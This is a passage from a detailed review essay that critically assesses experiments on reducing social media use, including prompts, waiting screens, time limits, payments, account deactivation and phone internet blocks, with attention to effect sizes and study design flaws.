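Li and colleagues take this as a sign that OneSight gave people more control, but the study's design provides only weak evidence for that. Everyone went through the weeks in the same order and there was no control group, so a busy second week would have produced the same pattern. The researchers also don't make clear whether the figures cover time in OneSight or on social media in general. If they cover only OneSight, people could have spent any amount of time in their ordinary apps as well. The app also lacked features people wanted, including likes, comments, and friends' text posts and photographs from Facebook and Instagram.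 Some people might have stopped early because there was little to do.

The rise in the third week could equally be a rebound or a return to normal. Before the study, participants had estimated their daily use at about four hours.

### Short-video feeds

Most of this evidence comes from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube between 2018 and 2023, and short videos have since become a much larger part of social media. Recent experiments have interrupted or altered short-video feeds, but none seems to have removed one entirely. For example, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, ran a seven-day trial with 104 people on four short-video platforms. Long scrolling triggered a pop-up or an effect that gradually grew stronger.

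Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, came closer to isolating the feed's individual features. Their browser extension for TikTok could turn off autoplay, so people had to tap to start each video. It could also interrupt the infinite scroll, so people had to choose to load more after a fixed number of videos. Twenty people in their twenties tried all four combinations of these settings in a laboratory, using their own TikTok accounts on a tablet. Five of them had given up TikTok within the previous six months.

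| Version of the feed | Sense-of-agency score | Average overestimate of session length |
|---|---|---|
| Normal TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Having to tap to play each video made people feel significantly more in control. "Load more" alone had no significant effect, but people preferred it because they often opened TikTok to get absorbed, and tapping for every video spoiled that. One participant found the breaks from "Load more" less annoying and said they slightly raised awareness of the time spent.

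Participants overestimated how long their sessions had lasted, contrary to the common idea that time flies on TikTok. Monge Roffarello and De Luca suggest that this is because a rapid series of unrelated videos feels busy and fragmented. Sitting in a laboratory waiting to be interrupted may also have made the time seem longer. The researchers ended every session after 4 to 12 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have stopped sooner. This matters because a break in the scroll is most likely to help someone who wants to leave but hasn't got round to it.

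Researchers haven't repeated the Facebook experiments on short videos for practical reasons. Browser extensions can hide parts of a web page but can't easily change a phone app, and people watch most short videos on their phones. Barua and colleagues built Compass for YouTube Shorts on desktop computers and describe moving it to phones as an open problem. The feed also makes up much more of TikTok than of Facebook. A student who loses the Facebook feed still has messages, groups and events, but hiding TikTok's feed removes most of the reason to open the app, so the result would be hard to tell apart from blocking the app.

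## Experiments with prompts, reminders and short waits

Hiding the feed inside a phone app is difficult. Prompts and short waits are easier to add because they leave the feed unchanged. They give people a moment to decide whether to open it or keep using it.

### The Danish experiment

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes an experiment with 269 Danish iPhone users aged 13 to 17. They installed a version of one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open social media. Between September and December 2024, it logged their use for two weeks without interrupting them, then showed prompts for four weeks. The participants were volunteers, 70% of them girls, and received a gift card worth about €54 if they finished. Chance decided which prompt each person got:

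- The Reflection group (87 people) saw two questions at every fifth opening, about why they wanted to use the app and how they were feeling. They picked from 13 reasons and 12 feelings.
- The Planning group (89 people) set a time limit at every opening, up to 45 minutes. Anyone who reached the limit got a reminder, and could have more time after a small task such as tracing a pattern on the screen.
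- The Waiting group (93 people) watched a six-second animation at every opening that told them to take a deep breath. They then saw how often they had opened the app in the past 24 hours and chose whether to continue.

People in all three groups could cancel instead of continuing to the app. Before the prompts began, participants spent an average of 3 hours 19 minutes a day on social media, and the median participant had 50 sessions a day.

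| | Reflection | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in daily time, plain averages | −13.5% | −36.8% | −41.3% |
| Change in daily time, from the model | −7% (not significant) | −31% | −36% |
| Difference from the Reflection group, from the model | | −26% | −31% |
| Share of prompts at which people cancelled | 13.8% | 22.6% | 27.6% |

Every group received prompts, so the 31% and 36% falls that the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority reports are before-and-after changes, and use might have fallen anyway. The third row compares each group with the Reflection group, which removes any change the groups shared. The authority's technical appendix gives a change of −0.073 on a logarithmic scale for the Reflection group and a further −0.295 for the Planning group. Adding the two gives e^−0.368 ≈ 0.69, the reported fall of 31%. The second alone gives e^−0.295 ≈ 0.74, or 26% less time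 than if the Planning group had changed like the Reflection group.

This comparison may understate the effect, because the Reflection group's occasional prompts could have reduced its use a little. If those prompts didn't increase use, and use wouldn't have risen without any prompts, the best estimate of the reduction is between 26% and 31% for planning and between 31% and 36% for waiting. Allowing for sampling error, the published standard errors imply a reduction compared with reflection of 17% to 34% for planning and 23% to 39% for waiting. Those ranges are probably too narrow, because the model uses three-day rolling averages, so neighbouring days share data. The results don't show that waiting works better than planning.

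The experiment also can't show whether reflection questions are weak or just appeared too rarely. People canceled less often when they saw one, which is some evidence that the questions themselves are weak.

### Fewer sessions, but longer ones

According to the model, the Waiting group had 59% fewer sessions, but the average session was 40% longer. A person's daily time on social media is the number of sessions multiplied by their average length, so the longer sessions partly offset the drop in their number. Multiplying the two estimates (0.41 × 1.40 ≈ 0.57) would imply a 43% fall in total time, whereas the model's estimate is 36%.

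| | Sessions | Average length | The two multiplied | Reported change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, from the models | −59% | +40% | −43% | −36% |
| Waiting, plain averages | −60% | +24% | −50% | −41% |
| Planning, from the models | −38% | +27% | −21% | −31% |
| Planning, plain averages | −39% | +6% | −35% | −37% |

The last two columns can differ because multiplying the number of sessions by their average length gives total time for one person on one day, but multiplying averages across people may not give their average time. Suppose two people each spend 100 minutes a day on the feed, one in 10 sessions of 10 minutes and the other in 50 sessions of 2 minutes. With prompts, the first has 8 sessions of 10 minutes and the second has 12 sessions of 5 minutes. Their average time falls by 30%, from 100 minutes to 70. Their average number of sessions falls from 30 to 10, while the average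 of their two session lengths rises from 6 minutes to 7.5. Multiplying the changes in these two averages gives 0.33 × 1.25 ≈ 0.42, which would be a fall of 58% instead of 30%.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority also used a separate model for each measure. Each model distinguishes a sudden change when the prompts began from a gradual change over the six weeks. Sessions in the Planning group gradually became shorter, which probably explains why the model shows a 27% increase in session length and the plain averages show only 6%.

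The average session can get longer even if no individual visit does. Someone might make six one-minute checks and four six-minute visits a day. If the wait stops them making all six checks, they have 60% fewer sessions and the average length doubles from 3 minutes to 6, but their total time falls by only 20%. People may also save up things to look at and make one longer visit, so that they wait only once.

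The Waiting group's averages fit either explanation. People made about 34 fewer visits a day and spent 77 fewer minutes, or about 2 minutes 14 seconds less for each dropped visit. Visits had previously averaged a little over four minutes, so the dropped visits may have been shorter than usual, or the remaining visits may have become longer. Counting long sessions before and after the wait was introduced would help tell the explanations apart, because only saving things up should increase their number.

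Skipping short checks may be worthwhile even if it saves little time, especially for a student in class. During school hours, time on social media fell by about 40% in both the Planning and Waiting groups.

### Who cut back most, and what stayed the same

Heavy users cut back more than light users. People whose initial use was one standard deviation above average (about 4 hours 20 minutes a day) reduced it by 42% in the Waiting group and 37% in the Planning group. People one standard deviation below average reduced theirs by 30% and 25%.

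This is weaker evidence than it seems that prompts suit heavy users. After an unusually heavy or light fortnight, people's social media use tends to move back towards its usual level, with or without an intervention. The Reflection group followed this pattern, with use falling 13% among heavy users and rising 2% among light ones. The difference between those changes was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 12 in each of the other groups, so the stronger prompts don't seem to have had any special effect on heavy users.

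People in the Planning group who scored low on a self-control questionnaire cut their time by 36%, compared with 25% for high scorers, while in the Waiting group high scorers cut theirs more (39%, compared with 32%). Planning also had more effect on people with high scores for social media addiction (38%, compared with 23% for low scorers), while waiting had about the same effect on both. People with poor self-control may benefit from the reminder that arrives when planned time runs out, which the Waiting group didn't get. But nobody has repeated the comparison, and the model's narrow margins of error make these differences look more certain than they are.

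The surveys found no significant change in satisfaction with social media, fear of missing out, perceived control, well-being or social connection. The only significant change was a small drop in the Waiting group's sense of overusing social media. With six measures in three groups, about one of the 18 tests would be expected to be significant by chance, even if nothing had really changed. Only 208 people answered the second survey, so the study could easily have missed small benefits or harms.

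Teenagers whose time on social media fell by about a third didn't report feeling more in control of it, which is the most important result here. Still, 71% of the Planning group and 56% of the Waiting group called the experience positive. Complaints mostly came from people who had wanted to reply to someone quickly.

The gap between last use at night and first use in the morning grew by about 16 minutes in the Planning group and 15 in the Waiting group. The authority calls this potential sleep, but someone who stopped using TikTok could have spent the time watching television. The app also logged only the phone apps participants had linked to it, so it would have missed social media use on a computer.

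### The wait and the option to cancel

The Waiting group's screen combined a six-second delay, a count of recent openings and a chance to cancel, so the experiment can't show the effect of the delay alone. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, tried to separate the effects of similar features. The app they studied showed a message encouraging people to think, made them wait and then let them cancel. In an online test with 500 people, the option to cancel had the strongest effect. The delay also worked, but the message didn't.

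The same paper describes a six-week field experiment with 280 people who chose which apps one sec should interrupt. They cancelled 36% of their attempts to open those apps. The number of attempts fell by 37%, and actual openings fell by 57%. The researchers did not measure time spent, which might have fallen much less, since in Denmark a 59% drop in sessions went with a 36% drop in time.

The drop in visits in the Danish Waiting group also came mostly from fewer attempts. Members saw about 30 prompts a day each and cancelled about eight visits. They made 34 fewer visits a day than before, so about three-quarters of the drop came from visits they never attempted.

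The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority points out that people could cancel only after the six seconds were over, so they weren't cancelling to escape the wait. That is a fair point about the eight cancelled visits, but it is impossible to tell from the logs whether people who stopped tapping the icon had lost the habit of checking or were just avoiding the wait.

### Longer use of one sec

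Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) studied a longer period in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, using past records from 1,039 people who were already using the app one sec. The records covered an average of 13.4 weeks per person. More than 80% of the attempts the app interrupted were to open social media, most often Instagram. People cancelled 33% of all attempts.

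The number of attempts per person fell steeply at first and began to level off after about 20 days. The share of attempts that people cancelled also fell. Haliburton and colleagues suggest that people had stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, so the remaining attempts were intentional. Some users said the same in a survey, but another said they had got used to the wait after a couple of months and it stopped them less often. Both probably happened, but a record of taps can't show how much each contributed to the drop in the share cancelled.

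The long-term trend also depends on who was still using one sec. Everyone in the sample had kept the app at least until the researchers invited them to take part, so people who had deleted it in annoyance weren't included. Only the longest-standing users could supply data for later months. The records don't cover use before installation or show how long people stayed in each app.

About 27% of users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records. These gaps most often began on a Friday and ended on a Sunday. Haliburton and colleagues treat them as breaks from one sec, which fits comments from users who switched it off for holidays. Attempts rose sharply just before a break, were high when the person returned, and fell again within hours. This suggests that people need to keep the prompts on, but that a weekend without them has little lasting effect.

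The app's makers helped with all of this research. Its developer, Frederik Riedel, is an author of both papers and worked with the authority on the Danish experiment, as did Grüning, whom one sec's own blog describes as part of its team. The authority analyzed the data itself and published the results that were unfavorable to the prompts, but a trial by researchers with no connection to the app would still be useful.

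### Once scrolling has begun

A prompt at opening is probably best at stopping visits that have no purpose. These are worth stopping because people in Guo and colleagues' study regretted them most. But a student who opens Facebook to message a friend has a good reason to continue and will wait six seconds. The feed appears only after the prompt has gone.

The same is true in the model by Kleinberg and his colleagues. A prompt at opening can prevent a session, but it doesn't change the moreishness of the feed. If a user typically views ten items they want and then four too many, preventing 40% of sessions prevents 40% of the excess viewing, but the user still views four items too many in each remaining session.

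The Danish Planning group saw a second prompt when their chosen time ran out. They stopped at 43.5% of these prompts, compared with 22.5% of the prompts at opening. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had reached their limit had already had some of what they came for and had to do a task to continue. The second prompt appeared only about once for every ten times someone opened an app, and people used an average of 27% of the time they had set. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority thinks that setting a limit made them more aware of time. They may also have set generous limits to avoid the interruption, since 24% of YouTube plans were for the full 45 minutes.

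### Vibrations and reminders during use

Okeke, Sobolev and colleagues (2018), in *Good Vibrations*, tested phone vibrations that interrupted people only after they had used Facebook for a while. Of the 78 Android users in India who enrolled through a website for paid online tasks, 50 completed the three-week experiment. In the second week, the phones of two groups vibrated gently every five seconds once people passed a daily limit, and stopped when they left Facebook. One group had a fixed limit of two visits of five minutes each. In the other, each person's limit was half their own use in the first week. The control group got no vibrations, but everyone could see their usage figures.

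Logged time on Facebook fell by 22.8% with the fixed limit and 23.3% with the personal one, about 8.5 minutes a day in each case. It hardly changed in the control group. In the third week, without vibrations, use rose again, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference from the first week. The two vibration groups had only 34 people, so the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect.

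The vibration didn't detectably change how often people opened Facebook. The Danish Waiting group showed the opposite pattern, opening apps far less often but having longer sessions. A vibration that starts when someone is already on Facebook can get them to leave, but it doesn't give them a reason to think before opening it.

Okeke and colleagues report that 26 of the 31 people who answered a final survey found the vibration irritating. Ten of the 31 were in the control group and had never felt it, so at least five of the people who called it irritating had not experienced it. The method may still work by annoying people, since the researchers designed the vibration to be unpleasant enough that people would leave to stop it.

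In a later trial, run in May and June 2023, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to use an app called Wellspent or to carry on as normal (*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, 2026). One of the affiliations listed on the paper is the company that makes the app. Wellspent users chose how long they could scroll before a full-screen reminder appeared, such as ten minutes, and how often it would return. They could always dismiss it and keep scrolling.

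By the third week, the Wellspent group had cut its time on the app each person found most problematic by about 29 minutes a day compared with the control group. Only 45 people supplied these times, copied from their phones' records. The Wellspent group also started higher, at 77 minutes a day compared with 59, so part of its drop may have been a return to its usual level. Scores for problematic social media use didn't change significantly, and confidence in managing social media rose by similar amounts in both groups. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (2025), which covers the same trial, found no significant overall effect on well-being, mood or stress.

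In the second week, people left the app within a minute of 33% of the reminders, but this figure is hard to interpret. Some would have left in that minute anyway, and the trial had no silent reminders for comparison to show how many. The total of 19,522 reminders is also surprisingly large, at about 80 a day for each person in the group, and some participants complained of a bug that repeated reminders after they had dismissed them.

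### Prompts that adapt

The fixed wait in one sec and the chosen interval in Wellspent don't adjust to what a person is doing at the time. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a 2026 review of 32 studies, describes a move from simple software controls towards systems that respond to context and use AI to adapt. Meinhardt and colleagues tested a simple example on short-video platforms, using an effect that gradually strengthens.

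There is a good case for trying prompts that adapt to what people are doing. An adaptive system could interrupt people after twenty minutes of videos but not while they reply to a message, which would deal with the main complaint in Denmark. But personalising prompts doesn't guarantee a larger effect. In Okeke and colleagues' experiment, limits based on each person's own use did no better than one fixed limit for everybody, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

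A good test would compare adaptive prompts with the same number of prompts at random moments during use. Otherwise, an adaptive system might reduce use simply by interrupting people more often.

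## Experiments with time limits, blocks, payments and deactivation

A prompt can make people think again, but they can always tap through it. Stronger measures include closing the app, paying people to stay away, and switching off the account or the phone's internet connection. The experiment in *Digital Addiction* is the most informative on these measures because it tested both payments and limits and followed people after the payments stopped.

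### Payments and limits people set themselves

Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment between March and July 2020. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media, to avoid attracting only worried users. More than half of the participants still thought they used their phones too much, though only 23% were moderately or very interested in setting time limits. The analysis covers 1,933 people.

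Every five seconds, an app called Phone Dashboard recorded which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day. Their figures for social media use therefore include ordinary web browsing.

The researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants to be offered a payment for cutting their use and, independently, 60% to be able to set limits, so some people had both and some had neither. The payment was $50 for each hour by which people cut their average daily use of the six apps over a 20-day period, up to $150. This works out to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. The researchers announced the payment three weeks before the 20-day period began.

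| Period | Effect of the payment on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks between announcement and start | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payment | −56 minutes (−39%) |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

After people could no longer earn money for cutting their use, they still used the apps less than the control group did. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app today makes a person want it more later. They acknowledge that the pattern could have other causes, such as people losing touch with online friends. Okeke and colleagues, by contrast, detected no lasting effect in their much smaller experiment with phone vibrations.

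People who could set limits chose a daily maximum for each app, and any change took effect the next day. Another random assignment determined whether and how quickly they could get more time after reaching a limit. One-fifth had a soft limit and could give themselves more time immediately. Three-fifths had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the last fifth couldn't get more time that day.

About 89% of the group set limits that would have constrained them at some point. If the limits had applied to people's earlier use, they would have cut it by an average of 53 minutes a day across all apps. Use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Roughly half of those 22 minutes went to other apps, for which people had been less likely to set limits. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

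The payment narrowed the gap between how much people used their phones and how much they said they would like to by about 9 percentage points, and the limits narrowed it by about 5. People in both groups were also less likely to say they had used their phones for longer than intended. These results bear most directly on self-control, but they rely on self-reports from people who knew which treatment they had received.

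### From 22 minutes to 31%

The limits cut social media use by 16%, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use. Their estimate is higher than the measured reduction because of how they model habit.

In the model, people decide in advance how much time on the apps would be worthwhile. At the time of use, they act as if each hour were worth slightly more than they had judged, and the researchers call this extra value temptation. Use also builds a habit, which raises later demand and fades over time. Removing temptation therefore reduces use immediately, and use falls further as the habit weakens.

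The researchers get the immediate effect from the limits, which reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. They get the strength of the habit from the way the payment's effect faded. Use fell by 56 minutes during the payment and 19 in the next period, so each minute cut in one period led to about 0.34 fewer minutes in the next (19 ÷ 56). To match the 12 minutes in the last period, each minute cut must also have had a direct effect of about 0.10 minutes two periods later:

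0.34 × 19 + 0.10 × 56 ≈ 12

The direct effects keep shrinking at the same rate, and 0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 and so on adds up to about 0.49. A permanent cut of one minute therefore weakens the habit enough to remove another 0.49 minutes, which removes another 0.49 × 0.49, and so on. This gives

Long-run effect = 24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 minutes is 31% of the 153 that people spent on the apps at the start.

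The first assumption behind this figure is that limits remove all temptation and nothing else. If some temptation survived, as seems likely when people could often extend their time, the true share would be higher. Allcott and colleagues call their estimate conservative partly for this reason, and most of the 19 alternative versions they calculated gave larger effects. But the true share could also be lower, because the model would count minutes lost to a limit as a self-control problem even if the limit cut off a conversation someone wanted to finish.

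The second assumption is that habit works the same way whether people cut back for money or because of a limit, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that. If the assumption held, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened. By the same figures, it should have risen from 24 minutes a day to about 41 in the last three weeks of the study, but in the final week it was 19. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments.

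About half of the 31% is therefore a projection that the limit group's behaviour didn't confirm during the experiment. The measured 16% is more reliable. The 31% could still be right for people who stay motivated, but the study was too short to show that, lasting only 12 weeks after the limits became available.

The model also includes an assumption about how people think about the future. Participants predicted quite accurately that the payment would keep reducing their use after it ended. If they had acted on that knowledge, they would have cut back by about 16 minutes a day before the paid weeks, according to the model, to make those weeks easier. They actually cut back by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. The 31% estimate comes from the simplest version of the model, in which people ignore such future effects altogether.

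### How much the problem varies

In a June 2026 policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott and colleagues report that the 48 minutes is spread unevenly across participants. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them (26% in the earlier paper) and more than an hour for 32%, including about 13% for whom they add more than 100 minutes.

The researchers inferred the spread of these amounts from how tight a limit people set, rather than measuring them for each person, so anyone who set no limit counts as having little or no problem. Some of those people were presumably content, but others may not have noticed how long they scrolled or wanted to bother with the settings. According to the brief, such tools suit people who know they have a problem and want to do something about it.

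The limits seemed to have the most effect on the people they were meant to help. On an overall index of the survey results, both measures had effects two to three times as large for people who had initially shown more interest in cutting back, or more signs of addiction, as for the others.

The cost of excess use to each person looks small. The payment results imply that a charge of $1.09 an hour would cut use by as much as the limits did. In the model, the excess minutes are worth less than the time they take, by anywhere from almost nothing to $1.09 an hour, so the average loss is about half that. For 24.3 excess minutes a day, the loss is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. That is close to the $4.20 that participants were willing to give up for three weeks' access to the limits.

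According to the brief, the experiment predates much of the growth of short videos and had no participants under 18. The results were similar among participants under 30.

### Limits that researchers assign

Other researchers have set people's limits for them. Penn Today's *Social media use increases depression and loneliness* describes the best-known example, a 2018 experiment by the psychologist Melissa Hunt and her students. They asked some of 143 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 10 minutes each per day for three weeks, while the rest carried on as usual. The researchers measured use with screenshots of the iPhone page that lists how much each app has run.

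Students with the limit became less lonely, and those who started with high levels of depression became less depressed. The groups didn't differ on most other measures. This evidence was promising but not strong, because the study measured seven outcomes and had about 70 people in each group.

Bradley, Howard and co-authors have since tried to replicate it in four studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* summarises their 2026 results. The first three studies had 644 iPhone users under 30. At the start, they were spending nearly three hours a day on social media, according to screenshots from Apple's Screen Time. Some had to limit their use for three weeks, usually to 30 minutes a day. The researchers also tried variations, such as limiting only the apps that people thought most affected their mental health.

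Of the 346 people who had a 30-minute limit and sent in later data, only 10% kept to it for even one week, and fewer than 5% did so for two. Well-being improved no more in the group with the limit than among people who used social media as usual.

In the fourth study, of 229 young adults, the researchers raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of the people with the limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and two met it every day. The limited group's use fell a little, but not significantly more than the control group's, and well-being again didn't differ between the groups.

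These studies are good evidence that asking young adults to stick to a low limit doesn't work, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people did stick to it. Suppose keeping to the limit improved well-being by 0.3 standard deviations, but only one person in ten kept to it and the rest changed nothing. The group's average would rise by 0.03. With 229 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison would be likely to detect only a difference of around 0.37 or more. Adjusting for people's initial scores would make smaller differences detectable, but not one as small as 0.03.

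People who are already distressed may respond differently. *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which distressed young adults who limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the same limit reduced loneliness among young adults with such symptoms. These young adults had more room to improve than Bradley's participants, and perhaps more reason to try.

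Exceeding a time limit may not matter much if people still cut back. MDedge reports that in an Iowa State University study with a 30-minute limit, people who went over it but reduced their use also benefited. That comparison wasn't randomized, though, and people who were having a good two weeks may have found it easier to use their phones less.

Cutting down might also work better than quitting. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which people gave up their smartphones, used them for an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved in the first two groups, and four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among people who had only cut down. Participants estimated their own use, so we can't be sure how much either group changed it.

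Reviews of this research also disagree. A 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and concluded that the effects were not statistically different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and objected that Ferguson hadn't examined whether the length of the intervention mattered. Pooling studies of a day without Facebook with studies of a month without it could hide a benefit that takes time to appear. Accounting for length still wouldn't solve the problem of people who ignore their limits.

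### Deactivating an account

Deactivation avoids most of that problem because people have no daily limit to keep. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, which reduced their time on Facebook by about an hour a day. They spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

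Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among participants who deactivated Facebook. After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook much less and valued it less. That weakens the argument that heavy use shows how much people value a platform, since some participants seem to have valued Facebook more before they tried living without it. The lasting fall in use is also consistent with the habit effect seen after the 2020 payments, though participants could simply have discovered that they didn't miss Facebook.

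*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports a much larger deactivation experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. According to Reason (2025), 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users took part, and eight of the paper's 27 authors worked for Meta. The researchers paid some people to deactivate for six weeks and compared them with people who deactivated for only the first of those weeks.

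An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of 52%. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

Reason treats these results as little evidence that social media hurts its users. That is a fair reading of the average effect on mood, but this average doesn't tell us much about self-control. Deactivation removes the posts people wanted along with the ones they regretted, so it could have little effect on mood even for someone who scrolls far too long. A limit that cut only the unwanted scrolling might do more good while saving less time.

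A small average benefit can also include a large benefit to a few people. If 22% of users lose less than ten minutes a day to self-control problems, as Allcott and colleagues estimate, there is little reason to expect those users to feel much better without an account.

### Blocking the internet on phones

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, tested a broader restriction. They asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to install the Freedom app, which blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and people could go online on a computer. Half of the participants had the block for the first two weeks, while the others served as a control group before having it for the next two.

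All participants had agreed to the block beforehand, and 83% said they were motivated to use their phones less, but only 266 (57%) set it up. About a quarter of all participants (119) kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days, the researchers' threshold for compliance. The researchers told participants that they would be paid whether or not they complied.

Despite this, phone use fell sharply. Among those who had the block first, average screen time dropped from 314 minutes a day to 161, according to screenshots from their phones. In the group still waiting for the block, it dropped only from 336 to 322. Two weeks after the block ended, the first group was back up to 265 minutes, still below its starting level. Even though people sometimes lifted the block, it evidently reduced use far more than a limit they had to remember. These figures overstate the block's effect, though, because most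 of the people who never installed it also dropped out of the surveys.

Well-being and mental health improved, as did performance on a test of how long people can pay attention. People also said they slept a little more, had more self-control and spent more time socialising, exercising and outdoors. The second group improved in the same ways when its turn came, so chance or the time of year is unlikely to explain the results.

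The first group's well-being rose by about 0.27 standard deviations more than that of the control group, which improved slightly. This is three times the 0.09 found in the 2018 Facebook deactivation experiment. Castelo and colleagues give a larger figure, 0.45, and say that the effect of blocking Facebook is only about a fifth as large, which matches the 0.09. Their figure is larger partly because they divided the average improvement by how much people's improvements varied. The usual method, used for the 0.27, is to divide by how much people differ from one another.

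Even that may be too high. People knew they were in a study of whether phones affect well-being, and those who had the block probably expected to feel better. Castelo and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the attention task, where expectations are less likely to affect the results. People may still have tried harder at it after giving something up for two weeks. About a third of participants also didn't finish all three surveys, and those who did had started with better mental health and attention.

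### Why the results seem to clash

In one experiment, people set limits, kept them for months and gave up money to have them, but in another, hardly anyone could keep to a limit for a week. The table shows how else the studies differed.

| Measure | Who chose the target | What held people to it | Use | Well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on six types of app, 2020 | Each person | The app closed, usually with a delay before more time | 22 minutes a day less | +0.04, not significant |
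| Payment, 2020 | Each person | $2.50 an hour | 56 minutes a day less | +0.09 |
| 30 minutes a day (Bradley and co-authors) | Mostly researchers | A request | 10% met the limit in any week | No difference |
| 60 minutes a day (Bradley and co-authors) | Researchers | Daily reminders | No significant difference | No difference |
| Facebook deactivation, 2018 | Researchers | No active account | 60 minutes a day less | +0.09 |
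| Phone internet block (Castelo and colleagues) | Researchers | A blocking app | About half as much phone use | About +0.27 |

The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures of success. Going from nearly three hours a day to 30 minutes means cutting use by more than 80%. Someone who started at three hours and cut back by 22 minutes, the average reduction among people with limits in the 2020 experiment, would still have used social media for more than two and a half hours a day, and Bradley and co-authors would have recorded a failure on every day of the study.

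People who choose their own limit can pick one they think they can tolerate and leave out the apps they don't mind using. An assigned limit ignores these preferences and gives people no particular reason to keep to it. Howard says there was little reason to expect that young adults who weren't especially motivated would manage it. But motivation can't be the whole explanation. Most of Castelo's participants wanted to cut back, and only a quarter complied. In the 2020 experiment, only about a quarter of participants had shown much interest in time limits at the start, yet most participants set some when the survey walked them through it.

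Enforcement probably matters more. Bradley's participants had to notice the time and stop by themselves when the feed was most tempting, whereas Phone Dashboard closed the app for its users. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), a set of interviews commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also suggests that enforcement matters. Families with children aged 13 to 17 tried one of three restrictions for a month in May 2026. Compliance was lowest with a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, which parents often had to negotiate over, and high when families deleted the apps.

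The pilots are weak evidence, because families could switch to a different restriction if they didn't like theirs, and the researchers relied on what people told them. A strict measure can work well for people who accept it but do nothing for those who don't. Families in the pilots widely thought that deleting the apps was too extreme to keep up, and some teenagers just went to another device. In Castelo's study, 43% of the people who had agreed to the block never switched it on.

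Users can override most limits built into phones immediately, but the Phone Dashboard app has versions that make them wait for different lengths of time before extending a limit. If temptation passes quickly, a two-minute wait might stop most impulsive extensions while still letting someone reply to an urgent message. Allcott and colleagues are now comparing the versions with different delays.

The studies also addressed different questions. The 2020 experiment showed that limits reduce use and bring it closer to what people say they want. It didn't show that limits make people happier, since well-being rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Bradley and co-authors found no improvement in well-being among a few hundred people, most of whom had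 barely cut back, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

The best test of whether choosing one's own limit matters would give everyone the same blocking app and randomly assign who picks their own limit. *Self-Selected Versus Assigned Target to Reduce Smartphone Use and Improve Mental Health*, the protocol for a trial that began in India in August 2023, describes a similar test. The trial compares people who choose a target for their phone use with people who are given one, and also tests payments. With only 156 participants, it could detect a large difference in phone use but would probably miss any effect on well-being as small as those in the deactivation experiments.

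## When measures backfire, fade or move use elsewhere

Limits that people set for themselves can fail in several ways. Someone who sets a one-hour limit on TikTok might scroll for longer than before, because an hour now seems reasonable. They might resent the limit and look for a way round it, keep to it but watch YouTube instead, or after three days delete the app that enforces it. A measure backfires when it increases the use it was meant to reduce or provokes resistance, so the term fits only the first two outcomes, though headlines tend to apply it to all four. Researchers need different data to detect the other two, displacement and abandonment.

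| Outcome | What the person does | What a study has to record |
|---|---|---|
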